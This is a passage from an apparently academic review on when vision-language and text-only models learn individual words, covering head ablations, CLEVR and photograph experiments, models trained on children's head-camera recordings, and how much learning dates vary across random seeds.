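
At step 20,000, silencing the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85. If the unit is nats, the word's typical probability fell from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 280. Silencing random heads made no real difference.

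Gather heads also became more common, from none at step 500 to 5.76 per context at step 20,000, but silencing them did no harm. Surprisal was slightly lower with gather heads silenced (4.69) than with random heads silenced (4.79). According to Ma, the test is too simple to need gather heads, because the scene contains a single relevant word and an aggregate head can get the information directly from it.

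This is causal evidence that the model uses these heads, which saliency alone can't provide. But random heads are a weak control. The researchers chose heads whose saliency ran to the right place in a particular context, and saliency already includes a head's estimated effect on the error, so these heads were likely to matter more than random ones. A stricter control would be heads that bring information to the same position from some other word.

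It would also help to know what silencing does in the mismatch condition. If an aggregate head carries information about whatever is in the scene, silencing it should make "book" less likely after a book scene but more likely after a toy scene. The paper reports surprisal after silencing but not the gain, so we can't confirm from these results that the heads work this way.

### Behavioural and internal dates

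The results for the 12-layer transformer suggest several dates for when it began to use the scene.

| What changes | When |
|---|---|
| Silencing the aggregate heads first has a measurable effect | between steps 500 and 5,000 |
| Co-occurrence starts to explain less of the gain | about step 4,500 |
| Saliency from thing to word starts to rise in layers 7 to 9 | about step 4,500 |
| The tuned lens shows a marked drop in surprisal from layer 7 | by step 10,000 |
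| The effect of silencing reaches half its size at step 20,000 | between steps 5,000 and 10,000 |

The first and last rows use the same intervention but different criteria. With only four checkpoints, neither date can be precise. The effect was still growing at the end, so a longer run would probably have given a later halfway point.

Ordinary surprisal would have given a misleading date. It fell by 2.96 between steps 500 and 5,000, well over half of its total fall between steps 500 and 20,000, but silencing the aggregate heads at step 5,000 raised it by only 0.13. Most of the early improvement must have come from elsewhere, probably from learning which words are common and which fit the sentence. Between steps 5,000 and 20,000, surprisal fell by another 1.61, and the increase caused by silencing the heads grew by 0.72. The aggregate heads seem to account for a much larger share of this later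 improvement, although the fall in surprisal and the effect of silencing aren't strictly comparable, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a silenced head.

The number of heads is a poor basis for a date because it depends on the 30% threshold. Counting only the heads above a threshold can make a gradual change look sudden, as accuracy on single questions can. The average at step 500 was 0.07, so nearly all contexts had no head above the threshold, but heads could still have been developing below it.

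These dates don't apply to particular words, because the published curves average over all 100 nouns. The method could date single nouns, since the formula gives each one its own gain at every checkpoint. A researcher could date a noun to the first checkpoint from which its gain stays above 0.69 nats. At that threshold, a matching scene makes the word twice as likely as a mismatching one does. With only ten templates per noun, such dates would be fairly noisy.

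### The same test with photographs

The researchers repeated the experiment with a collection of photographs and conversations about them. In one version, written captions replaced the notes on the scene. In another, a vision network called DINOv2, whose weights stayed fixed, divided each photograph into patches and turned every patch into a list of numbers, which went directly into a 12-layer transformer. DINOv2 had learned from pictures alone, so its output could not already contain links to words.

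An image generator created each mismatch by redrawing the part of the photograph that contained the object. This test is demanding because the background remains, and a savannah suggests "giraffe" even without a giraffe. The gain was smaller than with captions, but it also grew over training, and R² again peaked early and then declined.

Training also took much longer. The researchers saved 16 checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 300,000, and by step 10,000 the text experiment was already half over. We can't infer much from the step counts about how much harder pictures are, because the two experiments used different data. The nouns also differed. Only 47 of those in the picture test are in the original list, and the rest run alphabetically from "accordion" to "cosmetics".

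Ma reports that the researchers also tried a DINOv2 with random weights. The match condition still did better than the mismatch condition, but training took many more steps and hadn't fully converged after 200,000, so starting with pretrained vision weights evidently saved a lot of training.

For photographs, a head counted as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its saliency from the picture came from inside a box around the object.

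| Step | Aggregate heads per context | Nothing silenced | Random heads silenced | Aggregate heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 32.30 | 9.21 | 9.95 | 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 35.63 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 9.42 |
| 200,000 | 34.99 | 7.76 | 8.15 | 8.95 |
| 300,000 | 34.15 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |

Counting the aggregate heads would have given the wrong date here. There were already 32 at step 20,000, when silencing them did no more damage than silencing random heads. By step 100,000, the number had barely changed, but silencing the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.58 more than silencing random ones. Large objects may explain part of the early number, because if the box covers most of the photograph, a head that spreads its attention evenly will pass the 70% mark without having learned anything.

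With a threshold of 90%, there were about 13 heads per context at the end instead of 34, but the order of events was the same. The link between heads and words was weaker for photographs than in the text experiment. In the text experiment, the average number of aggregate heads for a noun explained 85% of the variation in gain between nouns. For photographs, it explained 25% with the lower threshold and 18% with the 90% threshold.

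### Larger models

Wu and colleagues found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not disable them. Two later studies intervened on such models. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to draw a box around an object described in words. They ranked the heads by how much attention went from the model's answer to the right part of the picture, then disabled the top 20, about 2% of the total. Accuracy fell by up to 80 percentage points, while disabling 20 random heads had little effect.

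The researchers found these heads using a different task, but the same heads also mattered for questions about colour, position and number. This answers the worry about choosing and testing heads on the same contexts. When the researchers disabled the top heads, the models still produced boxes in the correct format, but in the wrong places.

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) redirected attention instead of removing it. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and forced 100 of its 1,152 attention heads to attend to one panel. The model's answer then described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Some model families had no comparable set of heads, so this way of connecting words and pictures isn't universal.

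Neither study used checkpoints, but one result from Park and colleagues bears on when the heads develop. Vision-language models usually start from a finished text-only model. The important heads were in similar positions in pairs of models built on the same text-only model but with different vision networks. Disabling the heads identified in one such model, Magma-8B, in its partner reduced the partner's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. The heads may have learned to look things up during training on text and later applied this to pictures. Or training on pictures may have led both models to use the same heads because it started from the same weights. Testing the heads in the original text-only model, and again at checkpoints from the training on pictures, could help to decide between these explanations. If the first explanation is right, part of such a model's ability to ground "horse" develops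 before it is trained on any pictures.

### Is this grounding?

In their plain-language summary, Wu and colleagues describe grounding as the tie between a word like "horse" and things that people have seen or experienced. The model in their main experiment has no experience of horses. It learns that one token in the notes goes with another in speech, which is closer to learning to translate between two vocabularies. Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary would be in much the same position if given a second dictionary of equally unfamiliar symbols.

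Ma argues that the interventions go further than earlier work on vision-language models, which had shown only that words and parts of pictures correspond. The interventions do show that information about the thing reaches the word and affects its prediction. But a model that merely translated between the vocabularies would pass the same test, so the photograph experiment is much better evidence of grounding than the text experiment, even though the text experiment found larger effects.

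With photographs, the models remained poor at naming things. At step 300,000, surprisal was still 7.69, a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200 if the unit is nats. The form of the test may explain some of this. It measures the probability that the noun comes immediately after a question such as "what is it?", although many natural answers begin with "a" or "it's". Both conditions share this difficulty, so it shouldn't affect the gain much. But a positive gain means only that the right object made the word more likely, which can happen long before the model would say the word.

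All the tests also use nouns. To apply the method to "behind", a researcher would have to change the relation between two objects while keeping the objects the same, as a CLEVR question about "behind" does. An aggregate head that carries information from one object to one word would not be enough, because the model must also work out where one object is relative to the other. The results for nouns therefore don't show when a model learns function words.

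### Features that change their meaning

Another way to look inside a grounded model is to follow single features through training. A feature is one number in the model's output, and it is easiest to interpret if it is zero for most inputs. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model with 55,296 such numbers for each picture or text, none of which could be negative. In the finished model, fewer than 1% of them were nonzero at a time. The model classified pictures about as accurately as an ordinary CLIP model.

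The researchers examined checkpoints at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. To find out what a feature represented, they looked for which of 80,000 pictures and which of 98,619 words activated it most. At 1% of training, or roughly 130 million captioned pictures, most features already responded to both pictures and words. In the examples they checked at that stage, the pictures and words also corresponded strongly.

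This suggests that the model links pictures with words from very early on, instead of first learning about each separately. But features at the 1% checkpoint were about ten times as active as at the end of training. A feature that responds to many inputs is more likely to respond to both pictures and words by chance, so the early date needs a stricter test, such as checking across all features whether each one's top words correctly describe its top pictures.

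Some features later changed their meaning:

| Final meaning | Earlier in training |
|---|---|
| dog rose | red fruits and various animals, then rose hips |
| David Beckham | goatee beards, then Ryan Gosling |
| Lionel Messi | sports pictures in general, then football |
| conjunctivitis | eye make-up |

These histories make it risky to date a word by following a single feature. The feature for "dog rose" responded to both pictures and words at 1% of training, but it would be wrong to say that the model had learned "dog rose" by then. A word can also move between features. When the former Gosling feature switched to Beckham, a different feature took over Gosling, so a researcher who followed only the first feature would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten him. It is safer to find the features that respond most to the word at each checkpoint and check whether they also respond to the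 right pictures.

Qin and colleagues leave open whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise. The histories are selected examples, and they note that findings from their sparse models don't directly transfer to ordinary CLIP models. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) studied the training of a more ordinary CLIP model. They described each visual concept as a region of the model's activations, with a direction, a spread and a range of lengths, and found that these regions shifted throughout the network. But in finished CLIP models, the region for one concept contained almost as many pictures without the concept as with it, so a shift in such a region is poor evidence that the model has learned to distinguish the concept.

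The Sparse CLIP histories also don't show whether the model uses a feature at a given checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) introduced a method for this with text-only models. The method fits one shared set of features to activations from several checkpoints, so that a feature can be compared across them. It then estimates how much switching off the feature at each checkpoint would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, and expresses that effect as a share of the total across checkpoints.

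One feature of Pythia-1B responded to "man". Its shares were 0.52 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. Because the feature mattered early and late but hardly at all in between, a single date would describe it badly. The same calculation could show when a feature of a grounded model begins to affect the model's use of a noun, if it used the preference for a matching word over a mismatching one instead of the verb forms.

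## Models trained on recordings of children's lives

Unlike photographs and CLEVR questions, recordings from a camera on a child's head place every utterance at a known point in the child's life. A researcher who trained a model on these recordings in order could find out which words it had learned from, say, the child's first 18 months. But most models trained on such recordings have received them in shuffled order, and their published scores are averages over dozens of nouns. The scores show that a model can learn nouns from what a child sees and hears, but not when it learned any particular word.

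### Matching utterances with frames

Much of this work builds on *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided about 37,500 utterances, each paired with frames from the same few seconds.

Their model, CVCL, has two parts. The first is an image network that turns a video frame into a vector. It had already been trained on this child's video, without words, and only its last layer could still change. The second part gives each word a vector and averages the vectors of all the words in an utterance.

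Contrastive training pulls the vectors of a matching frame and utterance together and pushes the others apart. If *uᵢ* is the vector for utterance *i* and *vᵢ* the vector for its frame, the error for that utterance is

Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) ],

where the sum covers all the frames in the batch and τ, fixed at 0.07, magnifies small differences. A second term does the same for choosing an utterance to go with each frame, and the total is the average of the two. With eight pairs in a batch, a model that can't tell them apart gives the right frame a probability of 12.5%. If the similarity is 0.5 for the right frame and 0.3 for each of the others, the probability is 71%.

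The recordings aren't labeled to show which word names which object. Video frames paired with the word "ball" contain a ball more often than other frames do, so training moves the word's vector towards what those frames have in common. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

To test a word, the researchers give the model four frames, one of which shows what the word names, and take the frame it rates most similar to the word as its answer. Chance level is 25%. The finished model scored 61.6% on 22 nouns with 100 trials each. CLIP, which trained on far more pictures, reached only 66.7% on the same test, partly because labels such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous in these frames. A criterion of 75% correct would therefore be too strict for some of the nouns, even for a model that knew them well.

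### More children and more hours

One child's recordings might happen to suit the method, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate models on recordings from three children, including the original child, called S. A speech recogniser transcribed about 500 hours of video, recorded when the children were between 6 and 32 months old. Vong and Lake tried three ways of processing the utterances, with three random seeds for each, and no way of processing them was consistently best.

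On the original 22 nouns, about three times as much training data from child S raised accuracy only from 56.9% to 63.2%. A harder test used 41 nouns that all three children had heard:

| Child | Training utterances | Held-out utterances that matched the frame | Accuracy on 41 nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 122,571 | 13.5% | 51% |
| A | 72,810 | 9.9% | 43% |
| Y | 71,101 | 10.0% | 49% |

Vong and Lake suggest that the models for child A did worst because A's parents often talked to each other about things out of view. Their counts, in the third column, give this little support, since A and Y had almost the same share of matching utterances. The counts use one random frame per utterance from held-out recordings, so they may miss a real difference.

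The published scores are for finished models. During training, Vong and Lake tracked the error on held-out pairs, but so few of these pairs matched that they kept only the ones CLIP rated as a good match. Without a filter like this, a learning curve for this kind of data may barely show that the model is learning.

In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in the BabyView collection. They trained separate models on seven amounts of data, from 3,000 to 1.69 million frame-utterance pairs, with three to eight seeds for each amount. They tested the models on stock photographs of 60 kinds of object.

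With an image network trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet, the model reached 81.6%. With networks trained only on BabyView video, it scored far lower at every amount of data, though still above chance for the larger amounts. All the networks could sort the test photographs almost perfectly, so the better network's advantage was apparently that it handled cluttered views of real homes better during training. The choice of image network can therefore change how much speech a model needs to learn "ball", even with the same recordings.

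These curves show how accuracy depends on the amount of data, not on training time. Frank and colleagues tested each model after every epoch to select its best version, but the curves include only the scores of the selected versions.

### How often speech matches the view

Models learn slowly from these recordings partly because people seldom name what the child is looking at. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured this in 325 hours of BabyView video from 19 children. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance fitted the frames recorded during it. They set the threshold for a match at 0.24, close to the score at which people could pick the right frame or utterance out of four half the time.

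On average, 12.64% of utterances matched, though the rate was near 8% in some families and near 16% in others. The rest included conversations between adults and remarks about absent things, such as the cows a child would see in Ohio. If a model needed 80 useful examples of "cup", it would have to train on 1,000 utterances of the word from a family with an 8% match rate, but only 500 from a family with a 16% rate.

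The rate also varies between words. Tan and colleagues found that utterances matched their frames better when they contained concrete words, and also when they contained common ones. Concrete nouns should therefore get earlier dates than abstract words of the same frequency, at least in models that learn by matching frames.

To test the effect directly, Frank and colleagues had Gemini, a commercial model, judge whether the utterance in each pair referred to something visible. It judged that about 10% did. Training on only those pairs gave 88.8% accuracy, better than training on all of them. Removing those pairs lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the same number of non-matching pairs raised it slightly.

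Even so, mismatched speech doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained models on 863 hours of BabyView video and on a similar number of captioned pictures, with three seeds each. In their test, the model chooses between two pictures, so chance is 50%. Their contrastive model scored 77.5% on nouns after training on captioned pictures but only 52.0% after training on BabyView. When the researchers gave three quarters of the pictures a wrong caption, the score was still 71.5%.

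The remaining quarter came to about 120,000 correct pairs, roughly twice as many as Tan and colleagues' rate would predict for BabyView. That difference hardly seems large enough to explain a fall to near chance. Poor visual features are a likely second cause. Lin and colleagues' image network had trained only on BabyView, and Frank and colleagues got good results from the same kind of recordings with a better network. The test pictures also came from an image generator and look quite unlike a child's view of a kitchen.

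### Steps, exposures, hours and ages

The time axis of a learning curve for a model trained on a child's recordings can show training steps, exposures to the word, hours of recording or the child's age. The table compares two checkpoints for a word that occurs in 100 evenly spaced utterances. It uses the size of Vong and colleagues' dataset and their eight pairs per step, and assumes that the recordings are spread evenly over the 19 months. The single pass through the data is hypothetical.

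| Measure of time | After 10 shuffled epochs | Halfway through one pass in order |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 47,000 | about 2,300 |
| Exposures to the word | 1,000 | 50 |
| Hours of different recordings | 61 | 30.5 |
| Child's age | none | 15½ months |

The first checkpoint does not correspond to any age, because the model has already trained on recordings from every month. The same problem arises early in the first epoch, since a shuffled sample already mixes all the ages. A checkpoint corresponds to an age only when the model trains on the recordings in the order they were made, because the model then has no information from later in the child's life.

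Training steps are enough to compare two words within one run. Counting exposures works better for rare words, as in CLEVR, but for these recordings it would be best to count only the exposures where the thing the word names is in view. Children also need fewer exposures as they get older. For example, Frank says a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

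Frank and colleagues assume 4,000 waking hours a year and 697 utterances an hour, which makes their whole collection equal to about seven months of a child's experience. The speech comes from 48 children, though, so it doesn't represent the first seven months of any one child's life.

To put children on the same scale, they assumed that a child who knows a word answers correctly and that any other child guesses among the four pictures. If a share *p* of children know the word, the expected score is

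p + (1 − p)/4.

At the usual age of acquisition, *p* is one half and the score is 62.5%. That score could also be the criterion for dating when a model learns an individual word.

On this scale, one-year-olds know few of the words, although they have already had more experience than any of the models. The children's scores then rise much more steeply than the models' do. Frank's earlier work found no acceleration in text-only models, and Frank and colleagues conclude that grounding alone doesn't cause acceleration either. Their models had fixed image networks and ignored word order, so a grounded model that also improved its vision and grammar as it learned might still speed up.

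### One pass in the order of recording

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a model on child S's recordings in the order they were made. They used 221 hours of video from ages 6 to 32 months, with 37,486 transcribed utterances. They were responding to a critic who argued that models that cycle through shuffled data hundreds of times can't support conclusions about children.

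Training on video in the order it was recorded is hard because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a model tends to forget old material as it learns from new. The model BabyCL divides the video into events of about three minutes and keeps two stores, one for video and one for pairs of frames and utterances. Each store can hold the latest 10% of the stream, plus a random sample of older material amounting to up to another 50% of the stream. BabyCL trains on a mix of stored and new material. It also learns from video without speech, by matching altered copies of the same frame and by identifying which event a frame came from.

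| Training | Accuracy on 22 nouns |
|---|---|
| Plain single pass | 27.5% |
| Single pass with about as much repetition as BabyCL | 36.4% |
| BabyCL | 43.4% |
| Shuffled, 400 epochs | 57.3% |

BabyCL's score is an average over three seeds. These figures come from the paper's table, and those in its text differ by up to two percentage points. The plain single pass was not clearly above chance. Its visual features were also poor. A probe trained on them could name only 18.4% of objects, compared with 45.7% for BabyCL and 60.2% for shuffled training. So part of BabyCL's advantage on nouns may come from better vision.

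Jiang and colleagues tested their models during training but report only the highest score in any run, 45.0%, and the average scores at the end. They could use the same checkpoints to plot the score for each noun against the child's age.

Such dates could still mislead, because the learning rate falls to zero by the end of the pass and is only about 2.5% of its peak nine tenths of the way through. A word that first occurs near the end might seem hard to learn only because the weights are barely changing. A constant learning rate would avoid this. Age also doesn't match exposure, because by the checkpoint for 18 months the model has been trained on many of the earlier utterances several times.

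A checkpoint also doesn't match the child's age if the image network was pretrained on all of the child's video, because even an early checkpoint then contains information from later months. Jiang and colleagues describe BabyCL as learning from scratch, which would avoid this problem. But the 221 hours of recordings cover only about 2.5% of the child's waking time over those 26 months, so a checkpoint for 18 months reflects far less experience than the child had at that age.

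### Function words remain undated

The main tests in these studies use nouns. The simplest models couldn't learn "behind" properly anyway, because they average the word vectors, which gives "the cup is behind the ball" and "the ball is behind the cup" the same representation. In one version of their model, Vong and Lake added a vector for each word's position before averaging, but the average is still the same in any order. Their other two versions take word order into account, but the test gives the model only one word at a time.

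Lin and colleagues tested their contrastive model, which can use word order, on pairs of captions such as "The cup on the table" and "The cup under the table". After training on BabyView, it scored 50.1% on prepositions and 50.0% on negation, both at chance. The same kind of model reached 79.3% on prepositions after training on captioned pictures, so its design doesn't prevent it from learning them.

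The BabyView model scored 59.7% on comparatives such as "taller than", but this is weak evidence that it understood them. The test had only 102 items, and the model trained on captioned pictures scored 54.8%. A second type of model trained on BabyView scored 48.7%.

Phrases with verbs are also difficult. Jiang and colleagues used a test with two pictures and two phrases, each phrase fitting one picture. BabyCL got both pictures right in 12.9% of trials, which was the best result of the four methods but below the 25% expected from random guessing. Its separate scores for the two pictures imply that it matched the same phrase to both in about three quarters of the trials.

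Lin and colleagues tested only one selected checkpoint from each run, so even if a model had learned a function word, their results could not show when it did. None of these studies tests "and" against "or", or "more" against "fewer".

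## Why a date needs several random seeds

The five models that Portelance and colleagues trained on all the CLEVR questions differed only in their random seeds, but three learned to treat "or" mostly as exclusive and two as inclusive. A study that trained only one model could have reported either meaning, depending on the seed.

The seeds also affected the results for "behind" and "in front of". The average scores on both words dip slightly at epoch 6, but three of the runs kept improving, and the other two caused the whole dip. One got worse only on questions where the right answer was "yes", and the other only where it was "no". The researchers don't know why, and attribute it to random differences in the starting weights. Because the errors go in opposite directions, each model may have begun to favour one answer rather than lost what it had learned about the words. A reader who saw only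 the average curve could easily mistake the dip for a setback common to every model.

### What five runs can show

Suppose each new run has some fixed probability of ending up with exclusive "or". Three out of five runs did, so the exact 95% confidence interval for that probability is about 15% to 95%. The intervals for the experiments with altered training data are nearly as wide.

| Training data | Runs that favoured exclusive "or" | 95% interval for the probability | Standard deviation of the share of exclusive answers |
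|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 0.36 |
| Without "and" | 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% | 0.30 |
| Proportions from speech to children | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% | 0.19 |

The number of exclusive runs fell from three to one when "and" was removed. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance. Four of the ten runs in the two conditions were exclusive, and there are 210 ways to choose four runs out of ten. If the training data made no difference, all 210 are equally likely. In 100 of them, each condition gets two exclusive runs. In the other 110, the split is at least as uneven as three to one, so the p-value is 110/210, or about 0.52.

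With five runs per condition, three exclusive runs against none gives a p-value of 0.17, and the counts must differ by at least four to bring it below 0.05. With 20 runs per condition, 12 exclusive runs against 4 would give about 0.02, though the proportions are the same as 3 of 5 against 1 of 5.

The test is crude because it ignores how strongly each run favoured one reading. But the average share of exclusive answers isn't much more reliable. If 0.36 is the standard deviation between the five runs, the 95% margin of error on their average is about plus or minus 45 percentage points. Removing "and" may have had a real effect, and the improvement on "yes" questions suggests that it did, but five runs are too few to establish this from the exclusive answers.

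### Averaging runs that jump

To see how averaging affects a date, suppose five models score 50% on "behind" until they learn the word and 95% from then on. Four learn it at epochs 4, 5, 6 and 12, and the fifth still hasn't learned it when training ends at epoch 25.

| Epoch | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 11 | 12 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that have learned "behind" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average score | 50% | 59% | 68% | 77% | 86% |

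Every run that learns the word does so in a single jump, but the average across runs climbs over nine epochs and looks like gradual learning. With a 75% criterion, the average curve gives a date of epoch 6. With a 90% criterion, it gives no date, even though four of the five models passed 90%.

It is better to date each run first and then combine the dates, but the failed run has no date to include. The mean date of the four runs that learned the word is epoch 6.75, which is too early as a mean for this way of training because it leaves out the slowest run. If the fifth model would have learned "behind" at epoch 26, the mean of all five would be 10.6. If it would have needed 100 epochs, the mean would be 25.4. Finding the true mean would require training for longer.

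The median avoids the problem. Counting the failed run as later than the others gives a median of epoch 6, however long the fifth model would have taken. Dropping the failed run would move the median to 5.5. If three of the five runs had failed, the median would be "not reached by epoch 25". The median is also the closest match to the age-of-acquisition measure used for children.

Leaving out failed runs can even reverse a comparison between training methods. Suppose a second method succeeds in only two of five runs, at epochs 4 and 5. The mean date of its successes is epoch 4.5, so it looks faster than the first method, although it usually fails.

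Some rules for dating give a date even to a run that never learned the word. Under the halfway rule, a model that never gets beyond 54% on a yes-or-no probe has a threshold of 52%, which it may cross by chance at epoch 2. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found this problem in text-only models when they applied the rule to a million individual words in context. Some of the earliest dates belonged to 122 words that the preceding few words made very improbable. For 96% of these 122, the models never improved on chance by more than 5%. A researcher should therefore check that a run learned the word before calculating when.

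### Many runs of text-only models

Text-only models give a better idea of how much runs can differ, because several groups have trained them many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia models. Each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, now has ten runs, with 154 checkpoints per run.

Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, but answers to individual questions varied more. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000. On a test with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy while getting quite different questions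 right. Similarly, two runs could learn different sets of 50 words by the same epoch.

In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, training error spiked and scores dropped suddenly. If one run in five fails like this, as happened at that size, a researcher who trains five models has about a 33% chance of seeing no failures. It would take 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

The researchers also dated broad changes in the weights by sorting the checkpoints into five states, using statistics such as the weights' average size and spread, and noting when each run moved from one state to the next. According to *PolyPythias*, models with 160 million parameters left the first state at about step 2,000, with no measurable difference between seeds. Models with 410 million parameters left it at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even excluding the two failed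 runs. So how much a date varies between seeds can depend heavily on model size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same models to date individual abilities. In one task, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and must predict the final 9. They dated the ability to the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which the model gave the right answer the highest probability and the checkpoint before it.

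Models of the same size learned the task at very different points in training, and some smaller ones never learned it. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer jumped abruptly, so the differences in date don't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong.

Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the one before it. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the models had struggled because they had not learned where to attend. The aggregate heads that Wu and colleagues found in grounded models also carry information by attention, so the date when a model starts to use a scene may be just as irregular. Dating the grounding gain separately in each of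 their five runs would test this.

To avoid testing all 154 checkpoints, they repeatedly halved the interval in which the change must lie. This search works only if a model keeps an ability once it has it, which they confirmed for their tasks. It could give the wrong date for "or" in CLEVR, where scores rise and then fall.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* examines the failures more closely, with hundreds of seeds for each size of a small transformer. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any digit of the answer.

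As the models got larger, the proportion of successful runs and the mean accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. On a counting task, the mean even fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs did not get worse.

A similar split appeared in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The researchers reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies could not answer in the right format. With 10%, they formed two clusters, and with more than 20%, all 80 used the format. A model three times the size used it consistently with 10%.

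These experiments compare model sizes and amounts of data, so they show how often a model learns something but not when it does. The Qwen copies shared most of their weights at the start, so they probably differ less than 80 complete training runs would. Still, the experiments suggest that results will vary between seeds when a model has only just enough capacity or data to learn something.

### What stays the same from run to run

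Other studies have found that training follows much the same course whatever the seed. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer, the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV with six seeds each. The predictions of all the models first followed word frequencies and then word pairs, as Chang and Bergen had found, and then longer and longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

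A correlation of 0.93 between two runs is very high, but the runs can still differ on particular words. If the surprisals of different words have a standard deviation of 4 bits in each run, the difference between the runs on a single word has a standard deviation of about 1.5 bits. That is nearly a threefold difference in probability, enough to put the word above the threshold in one run and below it in the other.

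Chang and colleagues compared the learning curves of individual words in context across five runs. A typical curve was closer to the curve for the same example in another run than to 99.93% of the curves for other examples. Many of the sudden rises and falls also occurred in every run. Each run used the data in a different order, so these shared changes must have come from changes in the models at about the same point, not from the examples in a particular batch. Still, in a set of a million examples, the remaining 0.07% is about 700, so a typical example's curve is closer to the curves of hundreds of other examples than to its own curve in another run.

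The most precise dates come from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and the model has just read "A" again, they make "B" more likely. The researchers found that two settings predict the number of steps U before these heads appear:

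U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Three runs with different seeds averaged about 3,200.

For six combinations of settings, the average date ranged from about 800 to 20,000 steps. The standard deviation across the three seeds was 2% to 16% of the date, so the settings affected the date far more than the seed did.

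Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, though. If the dates follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anything from half to about six times the estimate. The spacing of the checkpoints may also have made the dates look more alike. With 16 sequences of 64 tokens, the heads appeared after about 21 million tokens, when the checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart. Differences of a few per cent between those dates depend on the lines the researchers fitted between checkpoints.

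Aoyama and colleagues dated the start of the rise in a head's attention, averaged over many positions in random sequences, and found that model size made no difference to the date. Baherwani and colleagues dated the point when one particular answer became the most probable, and found that larger models learned to copy a sequence earlier. All the runs may begin to develop the heads at a similar time but differ in when they can use them for a given sequence.

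### Shared phases, different words

The stable and unstable results are compatible because runs can pass through the same phases and still learn different things during them. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) showed this by measuring how much the predictions of five Pythia runs differed at each checkpoint, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over pairs of runs.

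| Training steps | What happens to the runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All give nearly equal probabilities to every word |
| 16 to 256 | They become more alike as they learn word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | They grow apart as they start to use context |
| After 2,000 | Larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do |

These phases occur at similar times in every run, but the runs diverge in the third phase. Prediction error kept falling throughout, so all the runs were improving, though in different ways. This matters for dating words because a grounded model also has to use context, in this case a scene, to show that it knows what a word refers to. A surprisal date that depends only on word frequency will probably vary much less between seeds than a date from a probe.

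The same study found that predictions for frequent words became more alike across runs, while those for rare words ended up further apart than at the start of training. Chang and colleagues also found that rare words varied most between runs, as did words that were unlikely given the four words before them. In CLEVR, "in front of" also varied more between runs once it was rare, as the theory of linear networks would suggest.

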